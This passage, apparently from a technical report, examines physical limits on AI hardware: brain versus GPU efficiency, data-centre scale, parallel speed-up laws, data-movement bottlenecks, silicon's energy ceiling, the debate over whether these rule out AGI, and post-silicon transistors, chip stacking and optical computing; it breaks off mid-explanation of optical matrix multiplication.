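A machine can be more capable than a brain without being more efficient. Another commenter under the reply objected to Cannell that, whatever the thermodynamic limit, one can "just make more GPUs" or grow larger masses of neural tissue. Cannell replied that chip factories cannot quickly expand output by orders of magnitude, and that in large clusters performance rises more slowly than spending. His original argument was also aimed at a specific scenario, in which an AI rewrites its own code and quickly becomes vastly more capable on the hardware it already has. Efficiency limits are relevant to that scenario but are weak evidence about what a society could build over decades.

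By Cannell's estimate, an artificial brain that used 10 watts at the brain's pace of about 1,000 steps per second would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster, which is the power of a few electric ovens. Each square centimetre of its surface would give off about as much heat as that of a current GPU, which existing equipment can cool. At a billion steps per second, the same brain would need 10 megawatts, and Cannell calculates that its surface would be hotter than the Sun's, assuming it lost heat only by radiation. A machine could also carry heat away with pumped liquid, as blood does in a real brain, or spread its parts over a larger volume and accept longer signal delays.

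Food supply and body size limit a brain to about 20 watts. At the same efficiency, a megawatt would power hardware equivalent to 50,000 brains. That hardware would work as a single faster mind or as 50,000 ordinary ones, depending on how quickly its parts can share data.

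## Clusters of silicon chips: what parallel hardware already does and where it stops

Data centres full of silicon chips already draw far more than a megawatt, and they are the standard that any other substrate has to beat. Their raw arithmetic capacity exceeds most estimates of a brain's. Memory and the links between chips mainly determine how much of that capacity can serve a single line of thought.

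### One chip, one data centre and one brain

Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for drawing images. According to Nvidia's specifications, each chip in its current generation, Rubin, can perform up to 4 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 3.5 × 10^16 on 4-bit numbers. (Nvidia also advertises 5 × 10^16 for running finished models, but that figure assumes many of the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip.) Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read 19.2 trillion bytes from it per second.

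AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, an unofficial reference page, lists a power draw of 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts per chip. That is consistent with Nvidia's figure of 40,000 chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, networking and other equipment.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest, with 1,246 megawatts of computing hardware and a capacity equal to 1,475,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* bases this equivalence on peak performance. If the measure is the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the whole site has a peak of about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

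These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, lists Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts, second to an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Hardware also performs well below its peak on real work. Together AI, which runs AI models for customers, estimates in *Research POV* (2025) that leading training runs reach about 20 percent of peak performance and that finished models often run at less than 10 percent. The table applies the 20 percent figure to all the hardware, although newer chips may do better or worse. Its figure for the brain's memory is the earlier estimate based on the measured variety of synapse strengths.

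| Machine | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Sustained FLOP/s | Memory in terabytes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | – | 10^13 to 10^17 | 59 to 590 | 20 watts |
| One Rubin chip | 4 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^14 | 0.288 | 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts |
| 100-megawatt Rubin site | 1.6 × 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 12,000 | 100 megawatts |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 2.9 × 10^20 | – | 1,246 megawatts, computing hardware only |

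A single Rubin chip sustains roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, the working estimate for a human brain, but it uses about 100 times as much power and has less than 1/200 of the memory. Colossus 2 sustains as much computation as about 290,000 brains if each brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 2,900 if each performs 10^17. It uses enough power for 62 million brains.

Clusters are also growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

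### Why more chips do not always mean more speed

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a job that cannot be divided limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a job takes one hour on one processor, and a fraction s of that hour goes on steps that must happen one after another. If N processors share the rest equally, the job takes s + (1 − s)/N hours. Dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

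speed-up = 1 ÷ [s + (1 − s)/N].

If 1 percent of a one-hour job is serial, 100 processors give a speed-up of 50, 1,000 give 91, and 10,000 give 99. The speed-up can't exceed 100 with any number of processors, because the serial part still takes 36 seconds. To keep a million processors even half busy, the serial part must be no more than about a millionth of the work.

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger job. Suppose the bigger job takes an hour on N processors, and a fraction s of that hour goes to serial work. One processor would need s + (1 − s)N hours for the same job, so the speed-up is also s + (1 − s)N. With 1 percent serial time and 10,000 processors, the speed-up is about 9,900. Gustafson and colleagues had already achieved speed-ups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors.

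Both laws are correct. Gustafson's applies when an AI company wants to train a larger network or serve more users in the same time, and Amdahl's applies when anyone wants one particular answer sooner.

Both formulas leave out communication, which reduces the speed-up further. Suppose a job divides perfectly among N processors, which must then combine their results in pairs, over log₂ N rounds, until one result remains. If each round takes a hundred-thousandth of the time the job would take on one processor, 10,000 processors give a speed-up of 4,300. The speed-up peaks at 5,700 with about 69,000 processors. With a million, it falls to 5,000, because the extra rounds add more time than the extra processors save.

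On real chips, data also moves more slowly the farther it travels. The table uses Nvidia's figures for a Rubin chip. The last column shows how many 4-bit operations the chip could do in the time it takes to move one byte.

| Source or destination of the data | Trillion bytes per second | Operations per byte moved |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own memory | 19.2 | 1,800 |
| Other chips in the same rack of 72 | 3 | 12,000 |
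| Other racks | 0.45 | 78,000 |

A program that needs data from other racks more often than once every 78,000 operations will leave arithmetic units idle.

The delay from distance alone is less serious. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre. Light in glass fibre covers that distance in about 50 microseconds, while a nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross a brain, so signal delay would not stop such a site from working at a brain's pace. But an H100 goes through some 90,000 clock cycles in 50 microseconds, so a cluster that exchanged data across the site at every step would waste almost all of its speed.

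### Data movement in training

Training a neural network means updating its weights many times in sequence. For each update, the cluster runs a batch of examples forwards through the network's layers, works backwards from the errors, and adjusts the weights. The next update cannot properly begin until these adjustments are ready, so training is partly serial however many chips take part.

Engineers divide the work within each update in several ways. They can give every group of chips a copy of the network and different examples, but the groups must then combine their adjustments. They can divide each layer among chips, but the chips must then exchange partial results at every layer. Or they can put successive layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line, but then some chips are idle while the line fills and empties.

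Each method stops helping at some point. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond a certain size the extra examples add little to the quality of each update. Splitting a layer into thinner slices shortens the computation, but the chips then take nearly as long as before to exchange their results.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modeled these trade-offs mathematically. For three-month training runs, they found that data movement begins to significantly reduce hardware utilization above about 10^28 FLOP. Above about 10^31 FLOP, a run becomes infeasible even if most of the arithmetic units sit idle. Much larger runs might still be possible with bigger batches, or with networks that have fewer, wider layers, if such networks learn as well.

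The largest site is fairly close to the lower threshold. At 20 percent of its 16-bit peak, Colossus 2 would perform 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months if it did nothing else. Two more doublings in capacity, which take 14 months at the recent pace, would bring a single site to about 10^28 FLOP in the same period. Efficiency may fall as sites reach the threshold, but growth need not stop there, because faster links between chips would raise the threshold.

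### Many copies or one faster mind

Running a trained network has its own bottleneck. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain the consequence with the roofline model, which limits the rate of useful operations to the smaller of two numbers:

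rate ≤ min(P, B × I).

Here P is the chip's peak rate, B is how many bytes it can read from memory per second, and I is the number of operations it performs on each byte. A Rubin chip needs I to be at least 208 to reach its 16-bit peak. When the chip generates text for one user, each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so I is only about 1.

The language model Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form. A Rubin chip can read them 137 times per second, so one user can receive at most 137 tokens per second. Generating tokens at that rate uses about half a percent of the chip's peak arithmetic rate.

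Serving many users together lets the chip use each reading of the weights for all of them, but it must also store a record of each conversation, which Patel and Singh put at 42.9 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. After loading the weights, a Rubin chip has room for only three such conversations, or for more than a hundred with texts of 4,000 tokens. Memory therefore limits both the speed of each conversation and the number that can share each reading of the weights.

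A brain-sized network would face the same limits. In an example Cannell gave in 2021, it took about 1,000 GPUs to hold one such network. Those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies of it at the speed of a brain, but they could not run a single copy 1,000 times faster because memory could not supply the weights quickly enough, even though the arithmetic units had enough capacity.

Rubin's larger memory reduces the number of chips needed. A network with 10^14 synapses, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 50 terabytes and fits on 174 Rubin chips. One with 10^15 synapses needs about 1,740. Each chip takes 15 milliseconds to read its full memory, so a network that uses every weight at every step can take 67 steps per second. The brain's stages of processing take about 10 milliseconds each, or 100 per second, so one copy of the network would run at about two-thirds of the brain's pace. The same chips have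 enough arithmetic capacity for about 450 copies at that pace, but the real number would be lower because each copy needs memory for its own activity.

These figures assume that the chips read every weight at every step, which a brain does not do. Neurons fire so rarely that only a small fraction of synapses receive a spike in any 10 milliseconds. A chip that read only the active weights could run much faster, but its memory access would be scattered and unpredictable. Patel and Singh note that GPUs handle such access poorly, though they read large regular blocks efficiently.

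Spreading a single copy over more chips can still make it faster, because each chip then has less to read. To run 1,000 times faster than a brain, it would have to complete a step every 10 microseconds. A Rubin chip can read 192 megabytes in that time, so a network of 10^14 synapses would need about 260,000 chips. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they would draw 650 megawatts, which is within the range of existing sites.

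Communication is the greater obstacle. The chips would also have to exchange the results of every step within those 10 microseconds, during which light in glass fibre travels only 2 kilometres. Some designs reduce the reading time by keeping weights in memory on the processor chip. Patel and Singh give Cerebras and Groq as examples. Such memory is fast but takes up much more space per bit, so a large network needs many chips, which must still exchange results.

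### The energy ceiling for silicon

More chips require more power unless each operation takes less energy. Ho and colleagues calculated that conventional silicon can perform at most 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. They got this limit by adding the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires, and they also checked whether leaking transistors would add much to the total.

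The midpoint of their range for switching, on a logarithmic scale, is 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation. The H100 shows why an operation could take far more than the minimum of 30 switches. It has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle, while a 16-bit multiplier by itself needs perhaps 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is still about ten times what the multipliers alone would need.

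A wire stores charge when its voltage rises, and the chip loses the stored energy as heat when it charges and discharges the wire. Ho and colleagues calculate the loss per operation as

E = C × L × N × V²,

where C is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged, and V is the voltage. They estimate each quantity in turn:

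- Capacitance has stayed near 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre since at least 2007. Better insulation could reduce it by at most about a factor of four, and Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold reduction overall.
- The H100's power and clock rate imply about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the spacing of the most advanced transistors. The same ratio gives 12.5 to 190 nanometres for future chips.
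- At least one wire must charge for each transistor that switches, so N has the same range as the number of switches, 30 to 3,000.
- Voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6. In theory transistors can work at 0.036 volts, but the current would then differ only fourfold between on and off, and the circuits needed to correct errors would probably cancel the saving.

The middle values give 5.5 × 10^-17 joules for wires, almost the same as for switching. Together they would permit about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. The published ceiling is about half that because Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges and averaged the results on a logarithmic scale. Whenever one of the two costs comes out high, it dominates the total, however low the other is. (The most favourable inputs for wires give 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule. The paper's table has 1.3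 × 10^18, apparently by mistake, since its discussion of leakage uses about 10^19.)

Leakage seemed a serious problem until manufacturers adopted transistors with a raised fin in the 2010s. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as older designs did, the chip would lose 520 of its 700 watts. With finned transistors, the total is about 0.01 watts, so Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of the final calculation.

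Their result is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. It applies only to digital chips that represent bits by electric charge, keep memory separate from arithmetic, and lose the energy of each switch as heat. It does not cover analog circuits, optical links, new nanomaterials or reversible computing.

The next table compares a 20-watt brain with the ceiling and with a Rubin data centre's peak of 1.4 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule.

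| Brain's FLOP/s | Brain's operations per joule | Silicon ceiling ÷ brain | Rubin data centre ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 9,400 | 28 |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 94 | 0.28 |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 0.94 | 0.003 |

If the brain's computation is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, silicon could eventually become about 94 times as efficient as the brain. If it is equivalent to 10^17, the two would be about level, and conventional chips could exceed a brain only by using more power. The advantage at 10^15 also depends on the precision needed to imitate the brain's operations, and would fall to about 24 times with 8-bit arithmetic and 6 times with 16-bit.

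### How much of the gap has closed since 2023

Ho and colleagues compared their ceiling with the H100, which performs 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic is then 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

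Rubin performs between 1.7 × 10^12 and 2.2 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, depending on which of AgentWiki's power figures applies. That is only 1.2 to 1.6 times the H100's efficiency, and it leaves a gap of 130 to 170 times.

Efficiency has improved much more for work that can move from 16-bit numbers on an H100 to 4-bit numbers on a Rubin chip, which gives 11 to 14 times as many operations per joule. But the 2023 comparison had already assumed a 16-fold saving from the change in precision, and Rubin's 4-bit rate is only 8.75 times its 16-bit rate. Measured directly at 4 bits, Rubin is still 240 to 310 times below the ceiling. Recent gains have come largely from using less precise numbers, which cannot continue for long below 4 bits.

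### The argument over physical limits and AGI

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues that limits like these rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dettmers helped develop methods for running neural networks with low-precision numbers. The argument begins with memory. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data movement improves more slowly. Memory already takes up most of a chip's area, and extra arithmetic units are useless if memory cannot supply them with data.

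Dettmers then argues that GPUs have almost stopped improving. In this account, performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from one-time additions such as matrix-multiplication circuits, faster memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Better organisation of whole racks might help until 2026 or 2027. Each equal gain in AI performance requires multiplying the resources used. Better chips used to provide much of that increase, but now companies must use more chips instead. In December 2025 Dettmers expected scaling to remain physically feasible for only one or two more years.

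For the same reason, Dettmers rejects the idea of an AI that improves itself without limit. Such an AI would still need more and more resources for each improvement, and would find little left to improve in chips or in the transformer, the network design behind most language models.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied that current systems are far from the limits of their hardware. According to Together AI's summary of the reply, training at 20 percent of peak leaves much of the performance unused, and 4-bit training could add more. Fu also argued that existing models are weak evidence of what the newest hardware can do, because companies trained them on older chips, before clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest ones were ready. He added that AI was already useful for difficult work such as writing fast GPU programs with human guidance.

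Fu's first point is strong for the near term, but the possible gains are limited. Going from 20 percent of peak to 100 percent would give a factor of five, and going from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic on a Rubin chip would give at most another 8.75. No real program would achieve the full combined factor of about 44. These gains are available only once, so they postpone the problem Dettmers describes without removing it.

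The small improvement in 16-bit efficiency since the H100 supports Dettmers's view that chips are improving slowly, but the physical limit for conventional silicon is still more than a hundred times higher than today's chips achieve. Clusters have also kept growing, with Epoch AI's record for a single site rising from 470,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025 to 1,475,000 in its latest figures. That growth came mostly from buying more hardware, as Dettmers predicted, so money and electricity will probably limit it.

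Even a halt in hardware progress would not rule out AGI. Three Rubin chips can together exceed 10^17 FLOP/s at peak 4-bit throughput, the top of Carlsmith's main range for the brain, and existing clusters have far more memory than a brain seems to need. Dettmers points out that small companies such as Moonshot AI have matched leading models with far fewer resources, which suggests that better methods can still do more with the same chips.

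The disagreement is partly about what counts as AGI. Dettmers requires it to do physical as well as mental work, and doubts that robots will be economical because training data from the physical world is expensive to collect. That objection would apply however fast the chips were. When the two discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast (*The End of GPU Scaling?*, 2026), Dettmers urged listeners to use AI agents or be left behind, and Fu said that agents could already help with some of the hardest programming work.

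## Transistors made of carbon nanotubes and two-dimensional materials

The smallest departure from silicon is to replace only the material that carries current through each transistor. Any gain would then apply to the accelerators that companies already design. The two leading candidates are carbon nanotubes, which are one-atom-thick sheets of carbon rolled into tubes 1 to 2 nanometres wide, and two-dimensional semiconductors such as molybdenum disulfide, which form flat sheets about three atoms thick.

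### What a transistor channel does

A transistor has two metal contacts, the source and the drain, joined by a strip of semiconductor called the channel. A thin insulator separates the channel from a third electrode, the gate, whose voltage determines whether current can flow. Electrons carry the current in an n-type transistor, while holes, the gaps left by missing electrons, carry it in a p-type transistor. CMOS pairs the two types so that one transistor in each pair is off, and almost no current flows except during switching.

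Shorter channels let more transistors fit on a chip, but they bring the drain close to the source. The drain's electric field reaches along the channel and lets current leak through when the transistor should be off. Engineers counter this by making the channel thinner, so that all of it lies close to the gate. In silicon this works down to a thickness of a few nanometres. In thinner channels, charges collide so often with the rough surfaces above and below them that their mobility, a measure of how fast they move in a given electric field, drops sharply.

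A sheet of molybdenum disulfide has no broken bonds on its faces. *World’s first 2D-material CMOS computer makes debut* (van Gerven, 2025) notes that charge mobility in such materials does not depend on thickness. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds that the gate controls a channel under a nanometre thick more tightly than a silicon channel several nanometres thick, so the transistor can switch at a lower voltage. Nanotubes are similarly thin, and charges travel along them with few collisions. In 2023 a team at Peking University made nanotube transistors that outperformed silicon transistors of the 10-nanometre generation.

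### The largest working machines

The first complete nanotube computer, in 2013, had 178 transistors and executed one instruction on one bit at a time. *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau et al., 2019) describes RV16X-NANO, a 16-bit processor with 14,702 transistors. It ran standard instructions from RISC-V, an open design that commercial chips also use, and its first program printed a greeting.

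Peking University researchers built a more specialised nanotube chip for neural networks. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A carbon-nanotube-based tensor processing unit*, arranged 3,000 transistors as a systolic array, a grid in which each unit multiplies, adds and passes numbers to its neighbours without returning them to memory. Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists* reports a power consumption of 295 microwatts and an efficiency of 10^12 operations per joule. The efficiency figure comes from a simulation of an 8-bit version. It is slightly below an H100's efficiency with 16-bit numbers, though the simulated chip has much larger transistors.

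WUJI, from Fudan University in Shanghai, is the largest processor made from a two-dimensional material. It has 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors and executes 32-bit RISC-V instructions. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor on two-dimensional semiconductor platform* (Zhang and Li, 2025) reports that it uses 0.43 milliwatts at 1 kilohertz, or 0.43 microjoules per clock cycle. Even if it finished an instruction in every cycle, it would execute only 2.3 million instructions per joule. One reason for this low efficiency is that molybdenum disulfide makes good n-type transistors but poor p-type ones. WUJI therefore lacks the paired n-type and p-type transistors of CMOS, and many of its circuits draw current even when nothing switches.

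A team at Penn State University solved that problem by using tungsten diselenide for the p-type transistors. *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer* (2025) describes the result, a very simple machine with a single instruction. According to The Express Tribune's *Penn State builds world’s first 2D computer using atom-thin materials*, the team made more than 1,000 transistors of each type.

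In 2026, Nanjing University, Suzhou Laboratory and Huawei introduced MAGIC-1000, which processes four bits at once and stores its working values on the chip. Electronics For You's *2D Chip Opens New Path for Computing* reports a density of 9,336 transistors per square millimetre, 57 times WUJI's.

| Machine | Channel | Transistors | Clock rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RV16X-NANO (2019) | Nanotubes | 14,702 | – | – |
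| Peking University tensor chip (2024) | Nanotubes | 3,000 | – | 295 microwatts |
| WUJI (2025) | Molybdenum disulfide | 5,900 | 1 kilohertz | 430 microwatts |
| Penn State computer (2025) | Molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide | over 1,000 of each type made | up to 25 kilohertz | picowatts, apparently when idle |
| MAGIC-1000 (2026) | Molybdenum disulfide | over 1,400 | – | – |
| Nvidia H100 | Silicon | 80 billion | 1.83 gigahertz | 700 watts |

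The H100 has more than five million times as many transistors as RV16X-NANO. The 6502, the 1970s microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, has roughly 4,000 transistors, which makes it a closer match for WUJI, but it ran about a thousand times faster than WUJI.

The slow clocks come from the circuits rather than the materials. Electronics For You's *Radio-frequency transistors break 100 GHz barrier* describes individual nanotube transistors that amplify signals at 100 gigahertz. In a processor, a signal must pass through many transistors within one clock cycle (up to 86 stages of logic in RV16X-NANO), and each stage must charge the wires and gates that follow it. Van Gerven puts the energy of one switch in the Penn State computer at about 100 picojoules, a thousand to a million times that of a silicon gate. At 3 volts, this would charge about 5 centimetres of ordinary chip wire. The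 machine's large, experimental layout therefore wastes far more energy than its thin channels could save.

### From thousands of transistors to billions

Unlike silicon, carbon nanotubes can be metallic, which means they conduct whether the transistor's gate is on or off. An ordinary growth process makes about a third of the tubes metallic, and sorting reduces that share to about 0.01 percent. Hills and colleagues calculated that a circuit with a million logic gates would normally need a share 10,000 times smaller, because a metallic tube weakens the difference between a logic gate's 0 and 1 signals, and the next gate may respond to the wrong value.

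Hills and colleagues got around this through circuit design. Some pairs of gates tolerate weak signals better than others. In tests based on measurements of 2,000 transistors, more than 99.99 percent of pairs of gates of the same type kept a safe margin, but only about 97 percent did when a NAND gate fed a NOR gate. Hills and colleagues set the design software to avoid the vulnerable pairs. Existing nanotubes were then pure enough, but the change increased energy use by up to 10 percent, delay by 10 percent and area by 20 percent.

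However, at 20 tubes per transistor, a nanotube chip the size of an H100 would still contain about 160 million metallic tubes, all leaking current.

Two-dimensional sheets avoid the problem of metallic tubes, but circuits made from them also fail too often. WUJI's published yield of 99.77 percent seems to refer to inverters, the simplest logic circuits, rather than whole chips. Zhang and Li mention tests of 900 inverters, and the Chinese industry site Laoyaoba quotes the Fudan team as saying that inverter yield directly reflects the quality of the chip. WUJI has enough transistors for 2,950 inverters. If each had an independent 0.23 percent chance of failing, all of them would work in only about one chip in 900. Real defects tend to cluster, leaving some chips with few or none. But a chip with 80 billion transistors would need a failure rate about 90 million times lower just to average one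 faulty transistor.

The record for digital logic in two-dimensional materials rose from 115 transistors in 2017 to 5,900 in 2025, doubling every 1.4 years. At that pace, the record would reach the H100's count in the late 2050s. Progress could be much faster if the new materials can be used in existing factories, which already pattern billions of silicon transistors on each chip.

A result from June 2026 makes this more plausible. The Belgian research centre imec, the equipment maker ASML and the chip manufacturer TSMC built n-type and p-type two-dimensional transistors on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, with 50 nanometres from one gate to the next, close to the spacing in leading silicon chips. The contacts had been the main obstacle, because current passes poorly from metal into an atom-thin sheet. Laboratory devices therefore used large contacts, which left no room for dense packing.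 The team reversed the usual order, making the tungsten contacts first and laying the sheet on top.

Tom's Hardware reports that 94 percent of these transistors switched correctly. That is good for a new process but far too low for a computer, since only about one in 500 circuits with 100 such transistors would work. The team also had to transfer the sheets onto the wafer, which nobody can yet do cleanly at the speed of a production line.

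Other groups have removed smaller obstacles. Researchers at Chalmers and Stanford narrowed channels to 25 nanometres without the performance loss that engineers had feared from damaged edges, according to ETN's *Ruotsalaistutkijat kavensivat transistorikanavan 25 nanometriin* (2026). The insulator under the gate also tends to slow the charges in the sheet beneath it. A Taiwanese team that included TSMC preserved most of the charges' mobility by placing a layer of aluminium oxide 0.42 nanometres thick between the insulator and the sheet, according to DonanımHaber's *Araştırmacılar, 2D yarı iletkenlerde önemli bir darboğazı aşmayı başardı* (2026).

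### What a new channel saves

A better channel mainly lowers the voltage a transistor needs, and the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. Hills and colleagues assumed 0.5 volts for an advanced nanotube chip. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to that level would roughly halve this energy.

Temperature limits how far the voltage can fall. Electrons in any material have a spread of thermal energies, and some always have enough to cross the barrier that the gate raises. At room temperature, the gate voltage of an ordinary transistor must change by at least 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold. The imec transistors pass 100,000 times more current when on than when off, which requires at least 0.3 volts. Charging a wire to 0.3 volts takes about a fifth of the energy needed at 0.7 volts.

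Lower voltages already work in small circuits. TrendForce's *Chinese Team Achieved Major Breakthrough in Carbon Nanotube CFET Architecture* (2026) describes nanotube inverters from Peking University, with the n-type transistor stacked on the p-type one, that run on as little as 0.2 volts. The complete machines, however, need higher voltages than silicon. RV16X-NANO needs 1.8 volts, so charging a given wire takes 6.6 times as much energy as at 0.7 volts.

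The table separates the effect of a new channel from that of stacking memory and logic in layers.

| Source of energy use | New channel | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Lower | No direct change |
| Leakage | Lower in very short channels, unless metallic tubes are present | Higher if the stack runs hot |
| Wire length | Shorter only if transistors can sit closer together | Shorter |
| Wire capacitance per metre | No change | No change |
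| Switches per operation | No change | No change |
| Fetching data from memory | Little change | Lower for data that fits in the stack |

Silicon transistors with raised fins already leak very little, and a thinner channel would keep leakage low as transistors shrink further. The ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated for silicon already allows for voltages below today's. A channel made of a new material could therefore help chips approach that ceiling, but its lower voltage is no reason to expect them to go far beyond it.

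Projections of the total gain vary widely. Hills and colleagues cite estimates that nanotubes would improve energy efficiency tenfold. Researchers in this field often measure efficiency as energy multiplied by delay, so a tenfold gain could mean a chip that uses about a third of the energy and runs about three times as fast. *A Valuable and Low-Budget Process Scheme of Equivalized 1 nm Technology Node* projects that two-dimensional channels would raise clock rates by 28 to 36 percent at the same power, or use 22 to 26 percent less energy per cycle.

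### Stacking memory on logic

The larger saving may come from processing these materials at lower temperatures. Making a good silicon transistor normally requires heating the wafer to around 1,000 °C, but the wires and transistors already on it tolerate only about 400 °C, so adding a second layer this way would ruin the first. Nanotubes avoid this because manufacturers grow them separately and then deposit them from a liquid near room temperature. Hills and colleagues used this method to run wires both above and below the transistors of RV16X-NANO.

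Molybdenum disulfide is harder to stack. The Fudan team grew its sheets on sapphire at 700 °C (Semiconductor Today, 2025), so a stacked chip would need either a cooler growth process or a transfer step like imec's.

Stacking shortens the path between memory and arithmetic circuits. With the wire capacitance that Ho and colleagues use, sending a signal 1 millimetre across a chip at 0.7 volts takes about 10^-13 joules, while a vertical connection 1 micrometre long takes a thousandth of that. Many such connections also fit side by side, so more data can move at once.

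The electrical engineer Mitra, in *N3XT 3D MOSAIC* (2025), attributes 96 percent of the cost of AI workloads to memory and 4 percent to computing. If energy divides the same way, a transistor channel that eliminated the energy used for arithmetic would save only 4 percent of the total. Reducing the energy used for memory tenfold would cut the total about sevenfold.

In December 2025, Mitra and colleagues presented a chip with layers of memory and nanotube transistors stacked above silicon circuits. The American manufacturer SkyWater built it on an ordinary production line, adding the layers at no more than 415 °C. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) reports four times the memory bandwidth and four times the computing throughput of a flat design with the same area and delay. Stanford University (2025) reports a gain of about ten times, but that figure combines hardware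 tests with simulations. The chip is good evidence that stacking helps, but it uses 90- and 130-nanometre technology, which is about two decades old. It is therefore weak evidence of how much stacking would help a modern accelerator, which already has fast memory beside the processor.

Stacking does not strictly require a new material, because manufacturers can bond a thin layer of silicon on top of a finished one. In *Designing Vertical Processors in Monolithic 3D*, Gopireddy and Torrellas had to design around slower transistors in the upper layer, so they divided the processor to give that layer less urgent work.

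### Heat inside a stack

A stack of ten equally active layers produces ten times the heat of one layer over the same area. Heat from the layers farthest from the cooler must also pass through the wires' glass-like insulation, which conducts heat poorly. Advanced Science News' *Diamond helps build efficient 3D computer chips* notes that the resulting hot spots reduce efficiency and cause early failure.

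One remedy, called thermal scaffolding, runs metal columns through the stack and spreads heat sideways through thin layers of diamond. Slides from Stanford University (2026) show a test with a heater 30 micrometres square that gave off 0.1 watts. The heater reached 304 °C under ordinary insulation and 48 °C with scaffolding. Its power density was about 11,000 watts per square centimetre, far above the average for any working chip.

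Scaffolding moves heat to the surface of the chip but does not reduce the total heat the cooler must remove. If a flat chip already runs at the limit of its cooler, each of ten stacked layers of the same logic can use only a tenth of that chip's power. Memory is easier to stack because most of it is idle at any moment. The brain can fill its volume with active circuitry because it produces only about 0.013 watts per cubic centimetre and has blood vessels throughout.

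### When the new channels might replace silicon

Shanghai Atomic Technology, a company founded by the Fudan researcher Bao Wenzhong, has the most ambitious schedule. It planned to have a demonstration line for WUJI chips fully running by June 2026. According to China Daily's *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip* (2026), the company aims to match 90-nanometre silicon in 2026, 28-nanometre silicon in 2027 and 5- or 3-nanometre silicon in 2028. Silicon manufacturers took about 16 years to get from 90 nanometres to 5.

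The established industry expects a much longer wait. Tom's Hardware cites an international roadmap that places two-dimensional channels in logic chips no earlier than 2034, and an imec forecast of about 2041. Two-dimensional materials will probably first be used commercially in simpler devices among a chip's upper wiring or on the back of the wafer.

Silicon is also still improving. In June 2026 IBM announced a design that stacks silicon-based transistors in two staggered layers and would fit nearly 100 billion of them on a chip the size of a fingernail. Evertiq's *IBM debuts ‘world’s first’ sub-1 nanometer chip technology* (2026) reports a projected gain of up to 70 percent in energy efficiency over IBM's 2-nanometre chips, but the only working circuits it mentions are inverters. IBM calls this the 0.7-nanometre generation, in which the international roadmap projects that two-dimensional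 channels will replace silicon ones.

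## Processors that compute with light

A chip with a new transistor channel still needs wires, and charging wires accounts for about half of the energy at silicon's calculated ceiling. Light can cross a chip without charging wires. Since the 1980s, engineers have tried to use light to multiply a matrix by a vector, which is the main calculation in neural networks.

### One multiplication in one pass of light

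A layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers (a vector) and combines them using a grid of weights (a matrix). With N inputs, output number i is

y_i = w_i1 × x_1 + w_i2 × x_2 + … + w_iN × x_N.

A layer with N inputs and N outputs needs N² multiply-accumulates. An optical circuit can do all of them while light crosses the chip:

1. For each input, a modulator sets the brightness of a beam in proportion to x_j.
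2. Splitters send a copy of every beam to every row of the circuit.
3. In row i, beam j passes through an element that transmits the fraction w_ij of its light, which multiplies the two numbers.
4. All the beams in a row reach one detector, whose current is proportional to their total.

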